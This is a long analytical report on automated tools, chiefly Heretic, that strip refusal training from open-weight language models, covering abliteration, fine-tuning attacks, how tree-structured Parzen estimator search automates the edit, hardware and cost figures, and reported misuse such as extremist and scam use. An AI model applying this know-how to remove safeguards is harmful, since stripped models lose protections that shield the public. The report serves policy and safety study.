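# Automated tools that remove safeguards from open-weight AI models: who can use them, how well they work and what follows for policy

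## Safeguards in open-weight models and what it once took to remove them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Developers usually train such a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training by editing them. Researchers demonstrated this in 2023. For the next two years, it still took programming skill and some understanding of how language models work internally. In November 2025, a program called Heretic automated most of the process.

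Heretic, the best-known automated removal tool, is packaged software that searches for a good edit to a model's weights, so the user does not have to tune one by hand. People who make and share the resulting models call them "uncensored", meaning that their refusals are gone or greatly reduced. How much difference such a tool makes depends on what the safeguards were, where they were located and how hard they were to remove before.

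### Weights and who holds them

Weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. A chat model typically has billions of them. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) likened them to the knobs and dials of a machine. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review commissioned by the British government and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Once the model has been trained, copying the file of weights costs almost nothing.

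The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts public access to models into seven levels. At the more closed levels, people can use a model only through an application, as with the image generator Midjourney v7, or by sending it requests from their own software, as with Anthropic's Claude 4. OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune GPT-5, which means training it further on their own examples, but doesn't give them the weights. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight, so anyone can download their weights. A few projects, such as BLOOM, also publish the training code and data. People often use "open source" loosely for any downloadable model, even though most developers withhold the code and data, and some, including Meta, attach restrictive licence conditions.

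Publishing a model's weights has real benefits. Groups that cannot afford to train a large model can adapt one to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and they can run it on their own machines without sending private data to anyone. Outside researchers can also examine it. Even in a largely alarmed article about open-weight models for CTC Sentinel (2026), Adam Hadley, executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, called them "among the most valuable developments in the field". The best open-weight models are also no longer far behind the frontier. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cited estimates that they trail it by 6 to 12 months. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a website that hosts models for download).

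### What travels with the file and what stays with the host

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Safeguards can be built into the model's weights or added around the model. The distinction matters for open-weight models because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the added safeguards.

A model's refusals are built into its weights. After training the model on a vast body of text, its developer trains it again on examples and human judgements of how it should respond, so that it answers ordinary requests and declines those judged harmful. This second round changes the same weights that store the model's knowledge of chemistry or programming, and every copy of the model includes those changes. The training mostly affects which requests the model will answer, so removing the refusals leaves its knowledge of chemistry in place. Hadley distinguishes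 capability from disposition: a system that reasons like a doctoral chemist will understand explosives, and its refusals determine whether a user benefits from that understanding.

Whoever runs the model controls the other safeguards. A company that serves a model from its own computers can screen prompts, block harmful outputs, keep logs, check who its customers are and close their accounts. Leading developers of closed models combine these measures with refusal training, so one safeguard may stop a prompt that another misses. But filters are separate programs, and account rules apply only to a company's customers, so a person who downloads the weights and runs them at home has none of these safeguards unless they add them. Hadley describes a stripped model on private hardware as having "no account, no logging, no content filtering". Some developers publish filters alongside a model, but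 as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone with access to the model can trivially disable them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which introduces software for testing open-weight models, likewise concludes that nobody can restrict access to something that is public by definition.

An inference provider, a company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it, can put filters and account checks around an open-weight model for its own customers. But customers who dislike the filters can switch to another provider or download the model.

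Closed models can also be misused. Users of both open and closed models find jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. NPR reported that people have done this by phrasing a request as a poem. But a jailbreak leaves the model's refusal training in place, and the developer of a closed model can respond by retraining the model, adding a filter or banning the user. An edit to downloaded weights is permanent, and the developer will probably never know about it.

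### Why nobody can recall a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI cannot roll back for its users. If someone finds a serious fault in an open-weight model, the developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it cannot make them, and products that other companies have built on the old version keep its flaws.

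Governments also lose a means of control when weights are published. Hadley gives the example of Anthropic's Fable 5, a closed model. When officials judge such a model to be a security concern, the company can withdraw access, because the model runs in one place under one operator. Once weights are published, officials have no operator they can instruct to do this. The risk also crosses borders immediately, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing open-weight misuse as a shared international interest. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report in favour of graduated release, describes the result of publishing weights as "permanent and widely distributed access to advanced capabilities".

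"Permanent" needs some qualification, because Hugging Face and GitHub, the main site for sharing software, can take files down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Takedowns do much less to stop a determined person, who can look for a copy that someone else has stored or reposted. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of who makes and redistributes these models, describes an account that disappeared from Hugging Face after the survey's data collection, though copies of the account's models stayed in circulation.

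The developer of a closed model can improve its defences every month in response to new attacks. The release of an open-weight model cannot be undone, so the refusal training it ships with has to withstand every method of attack invented later, and several appeared between 2023 and 2025.

### How the barrier fell

When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, the 70-billion-parameter version was the most capable open-weight model. Meta invested heavily in the safety of the chat version and described that work in detail, but did not discuss whether someone might undo it with further training. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did so in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, using LoRA, a low-cost form of fine-tuning, with one graphics processor and a budget under $200. On their own test of 783 harmful questions in seven categories, the original model refused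 744 (95 per cent) and the altered model refused 5. On an older public test of 520 harmful requests, the altered model again refused 5, about 1 per cent. Meta's unaltered models still refused between 35 and 55 per cent of the requests on that public test when subjected to a simple jailbreak.

The altered model kept its general ability. Its scores on two standard tests rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.63 and from 0.82 to 0.83. A human annotator read all its answers on Lermen and colleagues' own test to check the count of refusals, but that count does not measure whether the answers were accurate or useful to a criminal. The researchers did not release the altered weights, the training data or the exact method, so anyone who wanted to repeat the work had to assemble a set of harmful requests with compliant answers and then run a training job on a large model. A competent machine-learning engineer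 could do this, and the cost was already trivial in 2023, but lack of skill stopped most people.

Other groups reached similar results in the same year, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises them. Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred examples to undo a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken refusals, so a business adapting a model for its own purposes might weaken them by accident. Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through its developer's paid fine-tuning service. That result makes the contrast between open and closed models less clear, though the operator of a fine-tuning service can monitor it and shut it down, and keeps control of the weights.

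The next method came from research into how models work. In June 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal in 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, depended on one simple internal feature, which an edit to the weights could suppress. The edit required no retraining or collection of harmful answers, and cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. The technique and its later variants are called abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

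Arditi and colleagues concluded that their method "marginally lowers the bar" without substantially altering the risk of publishing weights, since everyone already knew that fine-tuning could do the same. They were plainly right about cost, because the difference between $200 and $5 would stop nobody. Their method also removed the need to make a harmful dataset, but the person doing the edit now had to know how to work with a model's internals. They described their work as an existence proof that relied on several rules of thumb, and warned that the method might not work on larger or later models. Someone still had to adapt it to each new model and check the result.

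Through 2024 and most of 2025, hobbyists published altered models on Hugging Face, some made by fine-tuning and some by hand-tuned abliteration. According to 10a Labs, this required a working knowledge of the transformer, the network design underlying most modern language models, and the ability to carry out the edit in Python. The skill was specialised, but a keen amateur could acquire it. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, overstated the difficulty when he told NPR that it used to be the job of a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory. 10a Labs counted roughly 640 accounts that had produced uncensored models before Heretic existed, and it is unlikely that many of them belonged to senior laboratory staff.

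Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic on GitHub in late 2025. The program searches for a good edit automatically, and 10a Labs found that it reduced the earlier workflow to a single command. Their data contain no models made with Heretic in October 2025, but in November it accounted for more than half of new uncensored models. NPR reported that a run could take as little as a few minutes, and Schwartz said that getting started now required an internet connection and a laptop worth about $400. Both figures must refer to small models. For models that home hardware can handle, users no longer have to understand what the program is doing. The very largest models still need more powerful hardware, and Hadley notes that abliteration at that scale is uncertain and often damages the model.

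### Why people want models that do not refuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observed that many users lack both the skill and the incentive to remove safeguards. Heretic largely eliminates the need for skill, at least for models that fit on ordinary machines. People have several incentives to remove safeguards, most of them legal.

Even critics of uncensored models accept their use in security work. Someone testing a company's defences needs to produce the kind of code and messages that an attacker would, and a model trained to be cautious may refuse. Schwartz told NPR that uncensored models help with cybersecurity research and with catching bad actors. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counter-terrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, said that police might use one to simulate possible attacks. Safety researchers also need to see a model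 without its refusals to learn what it could do in the wrong hands. Hadley, despite his alarm, wants every developer of a frontier open-weight model to try removing its safeguards before release and publish the results.

Much of the demand for uncensored models is for fiction and sexual content. Among GitHub applications that use them, 10a Labs found dozens of projects for erotic role-play and storytelling, mostly small and personal. General-purpose chatbots were even more common. Some of their users may be tired of refusals that make no sense to them, a frequent complaint about mainstream products.

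Safeguards also face an objection of principle. Weidmann told NPR that a "very small set of entities" was deciding what was acceptable, and that this produced a stifling intellectual climate. He compared AI models to search engines, and argued that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, existing power structures would be locked in forever. Some evidence supports the complaint. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels and colleagues (2025) questioned 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia in the six official languages of the United Nations. They found censorship in all three groups, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience. This is a reasonable ground for distrusting a company's judgement about politics, but a much weaker one for wanting help with explosives. A person who removes a model's refusals wholesale does not have to say which purpose they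 had.

Some people want models without safeguards for harmful purposes. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit organisation cited by NPR, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research how to destroy a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, a user asked how to get round a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. There is less evidence for text models, and it consists largely of anecdotes like the two above, because developers have no record of what people do with models on their own computers.

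## How automated search replaces expert tuning

Heretic finds its edits with hyperparameter search, a general method for tuning machine-learning systems. A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before a procedure runs and that affects how well the procedure works. Examples include the strictness of a spam filter and the speed at which a model adjusts its weights during training. The weights are not hyperparameters, because the training procedure sets them.

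Choosing hyperparameters used to be skilled manual work. Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011), counted between ten and perhaps fifty hyperparameters in the neural networks of the day, and wrote that the difficulty of tuning them made research on such networks "more of an art than a science". Karl, Pielok and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022), class tuning as a black-box problem, meaning that an engineer has to try settings to see how well they work and cannot calculate the result in advance. Each attempt may also be expensive, and the result may vary by chance.

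An automated search has four parts. The search space is the list of settings to vary, with a permitted range for each. A trial is one run of the procedure with one combination of settings. A score measures how well the trial went, and a rule determines which combination to try next. Grid search, random search and the tree-structured Parzen estimator use different rules. The search stops when it reaches its limit on trials or time, and returns the combination with the best score.

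### Grid search and random search

In a grid search, the engineer picks a few values for each setting and the program tests every combination. This works well for one or two settings. With three values per setting, two settings need nine trials, but ten need 59,049, which would take about 205 days on one machine at five minutes a trial.

Random search draws each combination of settings at random from the permitted ranges. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed that it is usually more efficient than grid search. Suppose that a system has two settings and only one of them matters much. A grid of nine trials tests only three values of the important setting, three times each, while nine random trials test nine values. Bergstra and Bengio found that only a few settings mattered on most data sets, but which ones mattered varied between data sets, so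 an engineer could not design an efficient grid in advance.

They also compared random search with experts who had combined manual tuning and grid search to tune deep belief networks, an early type of multi-layer neural network, with 32 settings. Random search did as well as the experts on four of seven data sets, better on one and worse on two. That is a good result for a method that uses no knowledge of neural networks, but it depends on good combinations of settings being fairly common. If 5 per cent of combinations are good, 59 random trials have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, because 1 − 0.95^59 is about 0.95. If only one combination in a thousand is good, a 95 per cent chance takes about 3,000 trials.

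### Learning from earlier trials

Grid search and random search don't use the scores until the end. A person tuning by hand uses them along the way, trying more settings near those that worked. Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues automated this with the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE).

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) starts with some random trials, for instance 30. It ranks them by score and splits them into a small group that did well, such as the best 15 per cent, and a larger group of the rest. It then builds a curve, l(x), that is high where settings in the first group cluster, and a similar curve, g(x), for the second group. *Hyperparameter optimization of hp-greedy reduced basis for gravitational wave surrogates* (2023), which applies TPE to astrophysics, suggests picturing such a curve as a smoothed histogram. TPE draws candidate settings from l(x), runs the one with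 the highest l(x)/g(x), records the score and rebuilds both curves.

Suppose a program has run 20 trials of a spam filter whose strictness can be set from 0 to 100. The best three trials had strictness 62, 66 and 71, and the other 17 were spread across the whole range. At a strictness of 65, l(x) might be 0.04 and g(x) 0.01, a ratio of 4. At 20, l(x) might be 0.002 and g(x) 0.01, a ratio of 0.2. The next trial will therefore probably be near 65. Dividing by g(x) matters because a region can contain several good trials just because the program has run a lot of trials there. If most of those trials went badly, g(x) will be high too and the ratio will fall.

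Bergstra and colleagues also justified the ratio mathematically. They wanted to pick the settings with the greatest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a new trial should beat the threshold between the good group and the rest. They showed that expected improvement is proportional to 1 / (γ + (1 − γ) × g(x)/l(x)), where γ is the share of trials in the good group, so it rises whenever l(x)/g(x) rises. With γ at 0.15, the formula gives about 2.76 for a strictness of 65 and 0.23 for a strictness of 20, so the expected gain from trying 65 is roughly twelve times as large.

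The "Parzen estimators" in the method's name are the smoothed curves. *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (2023) explains that "tree-structured" refers to search spaces in which some settings exist only if others take certain values. For example, a network with two layers has no settings for a third.

Bergstra and colleagues tested TPE on two image-recognition problems that had proved hard for random search. The table gives the share of test images that the best network from each search got wrong.

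| Method | Trials | Convex shapes (% wrong) | Rotated digits on photographs (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | up to 200 | 14.13 | 44.55 |
| Experts tuning by hand | 82 and 27 | 18.63 | 47.39 |
| Random search | up to 200 | 18.97 | 50.52 |

TPE found the best network on both problems, but on the digits the experts needed only 27 trials to reach their result, while TPE was allowed up to 200. TPE's advantage was that nobody had to interpret the results. Each search took about 24 hours on five graphics processors. Two problems are a small sample, and Bergstra and colleagues warned that this kind of search can settle on a fairly good region and miss a better one, in which case random search may be faster.

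TPE still performs well against newer methods. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, gave nine methods 24 hours each to tune 14 training settings for a small language model. They scored the results by how well the model predicted unseen text, where lower is better. The default settings scored about 0.991, random search reached 0.9873 and TPE reached 0.9768. TPE also wasted fewer trials, with 11 per cent running out of memory against 56 per cent for random search. AI agents restricted to the same 14 settings did clearly worse than TPE. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6, which could freely rewrite the training code, almost matched TPE at 0.9770. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which Opus 4.6 revised some of the proposals from another classical search method. Developers have released stronger models since March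 2026, so agents may do better now, but these results show that a search program can work well without one.

Bergstra and colleagues published TPE as free software in 2011, and abliteration had been public since 2024. Both methods were therefore available for anyone to combine before Heretic appeared in 2025, and Heretic's novelty was mostly in packaging them as one tool.

### When there are two goals

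So far each trial has had one score, which is rarely enough. If a program scores a spam filter only on how much spam it misses, the winning filter will be one that blocks all mail. The engineer also has to count the good messages that the filter throws away. Suppose that a search has tried five settings:

| Setting | Missed spam (%) | Lost good mail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 |
| B | 12 | 2 |
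| C | 12 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 6 |
| E | 8 | 7 |

B and C miss the same amount of spam, but B loses less good mail, so nobody has a reason to choose C. D is better than E on both measures. Karl and colleagues say that one setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and strictly better on at least one. An engineer can discard the dominated settings, here C and E, "without loss of optimality", as *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) puts it.

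A, B and D remain, and none of them dominates another. Moving from A to B, or from B to D, catches more spam but loses more good mail. These three form the Pareto front, the set of results where improving one score means worsening the other. The front is only an estimate, because an untried setting might beat all three.

The best choice from the front depends on how much a lost message matters, so the search cannot make it. Suppose losing one per cent of good mail is as bad as missing w per cent of spam. The total harm is then 20 + w for A, 12 + 2w for B and 5 + 6w for D. D does the least harm if w is below 1.75, B if it is between 1.75 and 8, and A if it is above 8. A person who uses email to keep up with newsletters might choose D, while a law firm would probably want A. The firm could also set a limit. If it will accept losing no more than 2 per cent of its good mail, B misses the least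 spam.

An engineer can fix the weights or the limit before the search begins, and the program will then return a single answer. But Karl and colleagues point out that people often do not know what trade-off they want until they have seen the alternatives. They give the example of medical tests, where telling a sick patient that they are healthy usually does more harm than the reverse, but it is hard to say exactly how much more.

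An automated removal tool scores each edit on how often the edited model refuses and how much its other behaviour has changed, then searches for edits that keep both scores low. Heretic does this search with the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), according to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026). Some edits do better on one score and worse on the other, so either the user or the tool's author has to decide how to balance the two.

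### Which judgements the program takes over

Before Heretic, someone who wanted to abliterate a new model had to choose settings, make the edit, examine the result and work out what to change. Heretic automates that loop. An expert can guess which settings matter and get a decent result in a few dozen trials. A program without that knowledge can compensate by running more trials, and computing time is easier to obtain than expertise. Automated search is also easier to repeat. Bergstra and Bengio considered poor reproducibility a major drawback of manual tuning, partly because it made methods harder for non-experts to apply.

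Other judgements still need a person, but the tool's author can often make them in advance. According to *Towards Human Centered AutoML* (Pfisterer, Thomas and Bischl, 2019), people contribute to automated machine learning by choosing the data, the way of checking results, the performance measures and the search space. In ordinary data science these choices vary between projects, because a bank predicting defaults and a hospital predicting readmissions have different aims. Users of a removal tool mostly want the same thing, a model that stops refusing and otherwise behaves as before, so the tool's author can make these choices once and build them into the software. *Whither AutoML?* (2021), an interview study of automated machine learning practitioners, concluded that human experts were especially indispensable in non-standard cases. Removing refusals has become a standard case, which helps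 to explain why users have so little left to do.

Users still depend on the expertise of the tool's author, because a search can find only what lies within its search space. Ferreira and colleagues tried to keep human choices out of their comparison by extracting the 14 settings from the training code automatically, but had to set the ranges by hand. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) similarly describes earlier work on automated machine learning as confined to "narrow, predefined search spaces". If a developer releases a model whose refusals work in a way the tool's author did not foresee, running more trials may achieve nothing, and someone who understands the model then has to change the tool.

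Packaged search changes the demand for experts mainly by letting everyone who downloads a tool benefit from one person's work. When people tuned by hand, every new uncensored model took some skilled labour. With a packaged tool, the skilled labour goes into supporting each new kind of model, and a few contributors may be enough to serve thousands of users. A defence that defeats the current version of a tool may therefore hold back most of its users, but only until one capable person publishes a fix.

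The user still has to choose the balance between the two scores, unless the tool has a default, and check the result. Checking is harder to automate. One participant in *Whither AutoML?* had rejected an automated system's output a couple of times because it was far too complicated for the problem, which takes some experience to notice. *Position* (2024), which argues for keeping people involved in automated machine learning, questions whether a program can reduce an aim such as fairness to a number and then optimise it, and concludes that people have to validate the finished model.

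Both works are about professionals, who are usually accountable to someone if a model fails. A hobbyist can skip checking an uncensored model and still have one that runs and answers questions. So automation has reduced the skill needed to make such a model much more than the skill needed to tell whether it is any good.

### What a good score can hide

A search program will favour any settings that score well, even if they do so for a bad reason such as luck. Suppose an engineer tests 50 equally good spam filters, each on a different batch of 100 spam messages, and each filter misses 10 per cent of spam in the long run. There is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one filter will miss four or fewer messages, and the engineer will then pick a filter that seems more than twice as good as it is. Such lucky results become more likely as the search tries more settings.

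Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how much damage this does in practice. They reanalysed the records of seven large tuning studies, comparing the scores that guided each search with scores on separate test data. In roughly 60 per cent of the searches, the final settings did at least as well on the test data as any settings that had scored best earlier in the search. In about 10 per cent, they did worse than the default or the first settings tried. The problem was more serious when there was little data. None of the studies concerned refusals, so these percentages do not apply to removal tools, but a tool that scores its edits on a limited set of test requests runs the same risk. The usual remedy, which Karl and colleagues recommend, is to keep some test data out of the search entirely and use it only to assess the final choice.

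Fresh data does not help if the score measures the wrong thing. A program might, for example, count a response as a refusal whenever it contains a phrase such as "I can't help with that". *Guardrails Under Test*, Adam Hadley's article in CTC Sentinel, describes a pilot benchmark in which 15 per cent of responses to terrorism-related requests opened with a warning or refusal and then supplied the content anyway. A program that looks only for the phrases would count many of those as refusals. It could also count a useless answer as compliance because the answer contains none of the phrases. Young notes that removal tools rely on scores that take little computation, and that these can differ sharply from the scores of stronger judges.

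A search program may need to score hundreds of trials, which is a reason to use a quick measure during the search and a better one at the end. A tool's author can automate that final check too, for instance by having a separate AI model read the responses. But a response that contains no refusal can still be wrong, and a user who doesn't know the subject will have trouble telling.

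## Who can now make an uncensored model, how fast and at what cost

There are four ways to get an uncensored model: invent a method of removing refusals, apply a known method by hand, run an automated tool, or download a model that someone else has edited. These take very different amounts of skill, and public claims about how easy removal has become often mix them up.

### Four levels of skill

Inventing a removal method takes the most skill because it requires discovering something new about how models produce refusals, as Arditi and colleagues did in 2024. Young sorts the methods into four families. Some of the refinements came from outside academic research. A few exist mainly as blog posts, and the published evidence for one of Heretic's own methods consists of notes its author attached to a proposed code change.

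Applying a known method by hand takes a programmer who can follow the research and adapt it. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) of the security company Cracken AI describe a demanding case. They wanted a model that would help with authorised hacking but still refuse other harmful requests. Their first attempts removed refusals on every subject, so they rewrote the pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that determine what the edit removes. They eventually produced a version of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, that refused 7 per cent of the cybersecurity requests in their own test set, down from 100 per cent, and still refused every request for explicit content. The effect was weaker on prompts from public benchmarks, where refusals of cybercrime requests fell from 88 to 51 per cent. Automated tools usually aim to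 remove all refusals, so a selective edit like this one still takes an expert.

A person can run an automated tool if they can install software, choose a model and start the program. Downloading a model that has already been uncensored takes even less skill, since the user only has to get a chatbot running on a computer, and hosted services do that for them.

The tools mainly helped people who can install software but cannot edit weights. Before Heretic, they had to wait for someone else to publish the uncensored model they wanted. Now many of them can make it themselves. The tools did little for people who invent removal methods. People could already download finished models before Heretic, so downloaders have gained mostly from a larger choice. NPR put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at about 600 in 2024 and over 6,000 in May 2026. Someone who only wants answers to forbidden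 questions rarely needs to run a removal tool, unless nobody has posted a stripped version of a particular model or the user does not trust a stranger's file.

### What the public claims rest on

NPR reported that Heretic needs only two lines of instructions from the user and can take as little as a few minutes. 10a Labs similarly described a single command. Neither count includes finding a computer with a suitable graphics card, installing the supporting software and downloading a file that may be tens of gigabytes.

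In the best-known example, the Financial Times worked with the AI security company Alice and used Heretic to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3. This took less than 10 minutes "without any specialist hardware", according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of the story. Meta published Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 140 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. The newspaper presumably used a compressed copy or a smaller version.

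An alert from the law firm Akerman overstated this result. It applied the ten-minute figure to several developers' models, including OpenAI's, and said that the user needed "only a standard laptop". The Financial Times' figure was for Llama 3.3, and the time for one model is weak evidence of how long models of other sizes and designs would take.

Noam Schwartz told NPR that anyone with the internet and a $400 laptop "can actually run this thing on their own machine". Schwartz runs Alice, which sells safety testing to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in the problem. His claim is hard to test because "this thing" could mean the removal tool or a finished model. A cheap laptop can probably run a small, compressed model that someone else has edited, but editing one takes more memory and much more computation.

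### Measured times and costs

The most useful independent measurements come from two studies by Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) ran Heretic on eight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each search ran 50 trials on a data-centre graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. The searches took 33 to 109 minutes, and seven of the eight finished within an hour.

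In the 2026 study, Young used a newer version of Heretic on models with 22 to 32 billion parameters. Each search ran 100 trials on one rented graphics card with about 140 gigabytes of memory. Searches took a median of 18 minutes with the simpler removal methods (range 10 to 62) and 81 minutes with a method that needs more computation (range 50 to 96). All of them took longer than "a few minutes", although a short search on a small model could plausibly finish in that time.

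Larger models did not consistently take longer in the two studies. Many of the searches in 2026 were faster than those in 2025, even though the models were about three times as large and the searches had twice as many trials. The newer card and software probably explain most of this. On the same equipment, a larger model should take longer because it does more arithmetic for every word it produces. In the 2025 study, the largest model was the slowest, but the fastest had 8 billion parameters, while several others had 7 billion.

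Computing costs are small. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour per card, the two median searches from 2026 would cost about $1.20 and $5.40. Young, the study's only author, produced 56 edited models with about 33 hours of search time, or roughly $130 at the same price. But removal was already cheap before Heretic for anyone who knew how to do it.

Automated search saves an expert's attention, but it did not save computing time. In Young's 2025 study, an older tool that makes a single edit without searching finished in about 2 minutes, while Heretic, which searches automatically, took about 45.

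### What still stops an unskilled user

Memory is the most predictable obstacle, because the amount a model needs grows in proportion to its number of parameters. The table gives uncompressed sizes. The first three come from Young, and the last two assume two bytes per parameter.

| Parameters | Size of the weights | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 9 GB | A gaming graphics card |
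| 7 billion | 15 GB | A gaming graphics card with 24 GB |
| 32 billion | 66 GB | One data-centre card |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | Two or more data-centre cards |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | A large server or several servers |

Young edited the two small models on a GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card that cost about $1,600 at launch, four times the price of Schwartz's laptop. Even on that card, some runs did not fit in memory at first, and Heretic automatically switched to processing fewer prompts at a time. By storing models in a compressed form, one of the older tools in Young's 2025 study needed less than 8 gigabytes of memory, while others needed 16 to 24. It might therefore be possible to edit a small model on a cheap laptop, if slowly, but neither study timed this.

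Renting a data-centre card solves the memory problem for a few dollars, but the user has to operate a remote machine and deal with crashes. In the 2026 study, two queues of jobs shared a rented card for a while and ran out of memory, so several searches stopped partway and Young had to resume or repeat them. Failed and abandoned attempts took up 6 of the study's 69 hours of recorded computing. A beginner may give up at the first error message, even if an experienced researcher would consider it routine.

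Nearly everyone working at home lacks the hardware for trillion-parameter models. Hadetskyi and colleagues used eight data-centre cards with a total of 1.1 terabytes of memory, which can hold a trillion parameters only if each takes up about one byte. Their work on 24 models of all sizes used roughly 600 card-hours, which would cost about $2,400 at $4 per card-hour. A company or a well-funded group could easily afford that. Expertise was the greater constraint, because the approach earlier researchers had used on smaller models did not work well on larger ones, and the standard edit failed completely on some models. Other people had nevertheless published uncensored versions of Kimi K2, which by the team's account refused between 0 and 20 per cent of requests. An unskilled person can therefore obtain an uncensored trillion-parameter model, but needs a very large machine or a hosted service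 to use it.

A tool may also fail to support a model's design. Heretic ran on all sixteen models in the 2025 comparison, while the older tools ran on between five and eleven. This coverage is a large part of its appeal to beginners. In 2026, however, the official download of one model lacked files that Heretic needed, and the program stopped before its first trial. Young worked around the problem, but a beginner might not have known what was missing. A model's design can also weaken an edit without causing an error. Half of the eight larger models in that study have a processing step that lets part of the refusal signal through after some kinds of edit. The program still finishes normally and doesn't warn the user.

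Failures of this kind are probably the hardest for a beginner to handle. One of Young's edited models refused more of the test requests than the original had. Heretic's phrase-based count of refusals differed from a separate AI judge's count by an average of 7 percentage points per model. Someone who tries a few requests will notice an edit that did nothing, but may easily miss one that works on some subjects and fails on others.

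Results can also vary widely between users. For one recent model, an edited copy on Hugging Face came with a report of no refusals in 100 test requests. Young used the same default settings with more trials and got 59 refusals. That search had been interrupted, so Young reran it from the start and got 63. A beginner who got a result like Young's would do better to download the copy on Hugging Face.

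### The missing experiment

No controlled study appears to have compared novices with and without an automated removal tool. The Financial Times' test was a single demonstration done with a security company. Upload figures do not show whether these tools help novices either, because experienced hobbyists who switched tools could account for much of the rapid rise in Heretic models that 10a Labs recorded.

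In a good experiment, researchers would recruit adults who use computers at work but have never programmed or trained a model, and randomly assign them to two groups. Everyone would have the same rented graphics card, two days, internet access and an AI coding assistant, but only one group would get an automated removal tool. To avoid producing dangerous models, the researchers could train a model to refuse questions about a harmless subject, such as gardening, and ask participants to make it answer them. The researchers would have to adapt the tool to that subject beforehand. Young cites earlier research on models trained to refuse harmless topics, so this is feasible.

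The main outcome would be the share of participants who hand in a working model. A model might count as working if it refused fewer than 10 per cent of a new set of gardening questions and kept at least 95 per cent of the original's score on tests of general ability. The people running those tests should not know which group a model came from. With about 80 people in each group, the experiment would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20 to 40 per cent. Before telling participants the result, researchers should also ask them whether they think their model works, to measure how often failed edits go unnoticed.

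The control group should have the coding assistant because a determined novice would use one. If that group did almost as well as the group with packaged tools, coding assistants would already have removed most of the skill barrier, and restricting packaged tools would achieve little. A large gap would be good evidence that the tools let people remove safeguards when they otherwise couldn't. The experiment would also be worth repeating with programmers who have no background in AI, since they may benefit most.

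### How soon stripped copies follow a release

A person who cannot get a tool to work can wait for someone else to release a stripped model. The wait seems to be short, though there is little dated evidence. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) that a start-up called Abliteration released a stripped version of GLM-5.3 on 31 August 2026. The model's Chinese developer had published the original earlier that month. One of the models in Young's 2026 study appeared on Hugging Face in August 2026, and by November other people had posted at least two stripped versions, which gives a looser upper limit on the wait. People have removed the refusals from some large models within days of release.

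These are individual cases, and people are more likely to report the quick ones. Upload dates on Hugging Face could be used to count the days between each major release and its first uncensored copy, but nobody seems to have published such a count. The copies would also need testing, because the first to appear may be a poor edit that someone improves on weeks later.

### Heretic after its developer

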